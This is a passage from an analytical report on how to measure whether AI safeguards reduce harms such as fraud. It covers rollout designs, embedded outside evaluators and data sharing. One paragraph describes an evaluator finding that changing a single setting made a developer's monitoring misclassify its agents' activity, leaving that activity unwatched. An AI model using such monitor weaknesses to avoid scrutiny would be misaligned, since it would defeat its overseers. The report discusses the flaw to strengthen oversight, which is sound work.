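| Chatbots with the filter | Total frauds if there is no open-weight alternative | Total frauds if there is one |
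|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 300 |
| A | 280 | 280 |
| A and B | 260 | 260 |
| A, B and C | 180 | 240 |

Adding the filter to each of the first two chatbots prevents 20 frauds a month. Adding it to the third prevents 80 if fraudsters have no open-weight model to turn to, because those who had been switching can no longer find an unfiltered chatbot, but only 20 if they do have one. The only developer to add the filter would find a small overall effect and might conclude that it was hardly worth having, even though a filter on all three chatbots could cut fraud by 40 percent.

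With numbers this small, researchers could detect the fall from 260 to 180 by comparing one month with the next, but to detect the fall from 300 to 280 they would need nearly a year of data both before and after it. Something else might also change the amount of fraud during that time, and three developers can introduce a filter in only six orders, so a coincidence would be hard to rule out.

Countries would provide more units to randomize. A regulator could draw lots to decide which of 24 countries gets a safeguard each month. This would suit harms that mostly stay within a country, such as sexual images that people make of classmates or colleagues. It would be much less useful for hacking, which easily crosses borders.

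Competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing when to change their products, so a regulator would probably have to set the dates. The stronger objection is that people in the last country would wait two years for protection. That delay would be unacceptable for grave harms, but it is easier to defend for common ones if a developer can't launch everywhere at once anyway, or if nobody knows whether the safeguard does more good than harm.

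### Evaluators inside developers

Shared data are only useful if they are accurate, and Brundage (2026) observes that outsiders cannot reliably check leading developers' safety claims. Embedded evaluators could help. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* as independent experts who have access similar to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices.

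In a pilot in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. The employee found that changing one setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor that activity. A developer whose monitoring had such a flaw could in good faith report very few incidents. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access data about the infrastructure.

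Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. By mid-October, six METR employees had equipment, desks and broad access at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. But Anthropic has kept customer data off limits, so METR could not follow banned users to other models. Charnock and colleagues also focus on developers' internal use of AI rather than misuse by customers.

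Evaluators could still help with these measurements by checking that a developer assigned a safeguard at random, or that its usage totals match its logs. They could also apply the same definitions at several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in one assessment over the same four weeks.

Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, limits on what evaluators can take with them, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival. The researchers point out that developers' own employees can sometimes move to a rival immediately, so evaluators might be the smaller risk.

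Evaluators are harder to make independent while the arrangement is voluntary. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer may invite evaluators when it expects good results, and that developers who take part accept legal risks that others avoid. For example, an American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Developers with the worst records would also have the most reason to stay out of any voluntary dataset. This is a good argument for making some sharing compulsory, with legal protection for those who report honestly.

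### How far data could reduce each obstacle

Sharing data helps most with harms like fraud, where each participant sees only part of the harm. It helps least with catastrophes, because everyone would hear about a large biological attack anyway, so combining the records of fifty countries would not add any attacks to the count.

Shared data could add surrogates for catastrophes and precursors to them, such as serious attempts to obtain dangerous materials. If there were one catastrophe a decade and 100 serious attempts for each, there would be ten attempts a year. Researchers would then need less than five years of data under each condition, with and without the safeguard, to detect a halving of attempts, compared with 460 years to detect a halving of catastrophes. But they could not assume that catastrophes had halved too, because the safeguard might have stopped only people who would have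 failed anyway. Checking this would again require enough catastrophes to measure the safeguard's effect on them.

| Obstacle | How far data could reduce it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No control units | A lot for common harms | Random delays and agreed dates create comparisons, but these miss effects that every group shares |
| Safeguards and capabilities arrive together | Partly | Separate launch dates and ablation tests help, but nobody should release the most dangerous models unprotected |
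| Spillovers | A lot between hosted models, little for private use | Account matching can find people who switch to another developer, but not people who run a model themselves |
| Rarity | Very little | More data improve surrogates and precursors but do not supply catastrophes |
| Poor records | A lot | Usage totals, overlapping lists and decoys help separate changes in harm from changes in use or reporting |
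| Adaptation | Partly | Repeated measurements can track a decline, but attackers may respond differently to the next safeguard |
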